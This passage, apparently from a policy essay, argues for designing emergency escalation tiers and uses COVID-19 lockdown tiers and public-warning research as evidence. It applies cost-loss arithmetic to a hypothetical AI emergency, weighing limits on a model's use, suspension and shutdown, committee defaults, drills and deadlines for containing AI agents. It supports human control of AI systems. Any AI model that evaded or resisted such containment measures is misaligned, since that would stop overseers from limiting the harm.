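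Frequent changes also wear people out. In British interviews about COVID-19 rules, reported in *Public perceptions of non-adherence to pandemic protection measures by self and others*, one participant said it was "impossible to keep up with the rules". But the evidence must realistically be able to reach the lower threshold, or the alert will never end.

Expiry dates help when officials have no incentive to lift a measure. Wales and Northern Ireland set time limits on their lockdowns in October 2020. The best time limit depends on when new evidence will arrive. If investigators need three days to examine an AI agent's records, a measure that expires after one day forces officials to decide again without new evidence. For containment measures, the expiry date should trigger a review rather than end the measure automatically.

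Low tiers should impose some burden, but little enough that weak evidence can justify using them. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* (2018) models an intelligence analyst who weighs the harm of a premature alert against the harm of a late one. If a low alert imposes no burden, the analyst should issue it immediately, and it then conveys no information. A measure that imposes no burden, such as keeping logs, should be part of normal operations.

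A committee also needs a default for when it cannot agree. In England, areas were in Tier 1 unless the government moved them, so indecision led to the weakest measures. The cost-loss figures suggest that the default should instead be to suspend the model. Suppose half the members put the probability at 0.2% and half at 2%. Suspending the model wastes about $110 million compared with limits on use if the lower figure is right, while failing to suspend it costs about $610 million if the higher figure is right.

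The default should be different for shutdown. If the members are split between 2% and 7%, a needless shutdown wastes $1.1 billion compared with suspension, while failing to shut down costs about $650 million, so the model should stay suspended while they argue. A named official should be able to overrule the committee, because members who prefer the default could otherwise get it by refusing to agree.

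Drills make measures cheaper and faster, which lowers the threshold for using them. If practice halved the cost of suspension to $100 million, the threshold would fall to about 0.2%. Practice may also help people respond. In the survey by Trainor and colleagues, people without a family emergency plan were less likely to take protective action, and this difference was much larger than the drop associated with a false-alarm rate ten points higher. However, cautious people may be more likely to make plans and to take shelter. Organisers should label drills clearly, since about 7% of respondents thought "false alarm" meant a test or a faulty siren.

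When no emergency follows a real alert, officials should explain why issuing it was reasonable. *Mobile Alert and Warning in the United States and Japan* reports that some participants in a Japanese workshop thought authorities should send alerts even at the risk of a "swing and miss". People who expect some false alarms may be less inclined to punish the official responsible, which would give that official less reason to wait next time.

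### Do the lower tiers invite delay?

Critics of escalation ladders can object that low tiers let nervous officials avoid hard decisions. An official can limit a model's use, announce that the plan is working and put off the suspension that the danger requires. Without the low tier, the official would have to choose between a strong measure and visibly doing nothing.

Delaying a response can greatly increase deaths. Knock et al., in *Key epidemiological drivers and impact of interventions in the 2020 SARS-CoV-2 epidemic*, estimate that locking down a week earlier in spring 2020 could have roughly halved deaths in England's first wave. Davies and colleagues found a less clear-cut effect for an earlier autumn lockdown, which would have saved lives in the short term but led to a faster resurgence after January because more people would still have been susceptible.

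Time spent in a low tier is worthwhile if it provides protection or information. Suppose the probability in the AI example is 6%, and each day of waiting takes ten percentage points off the share of the loss that a shutdown can prevent. A day's delay then adds $600 million to the expected damage. If investigators can establish that day whether the emergency is real, waiting is still the better choice, because they will probably avoid a $2 billion shutdown. The delay gains nothing if they will learn nothing more by tomorrow.

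The objection therefore holds when the low tier barely slows the danger and the evidence arrives slowly, as in much of England in October 2020. Tiers 1 and 2 hardly reduced transmission, and hospital admissions took about two weeks to reflect a change in the rules. The objection also holds when officials think they must try every lower tier first, even when the evidence already justifies skipping one.

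The case against a low tier is much weaker when the alternative is no action. Officials whose only measure was shutdown would hesitate to use it, much as governments resisted phase 6 of the pandemic alert in 2009. At a probability of 0.1%, limits on use are justified, but the two stronger measures are not.

Officials can keep the low tiers and still prevent much of the delay by setting a deadline when they enter one. For example, a developer could limit its agents' network access for an hour and commit to suspending the agents if it is still finding newly affected machines when the hour ends. Anyone who wanted to stay in the lower tier would then have to show that the limits were working.
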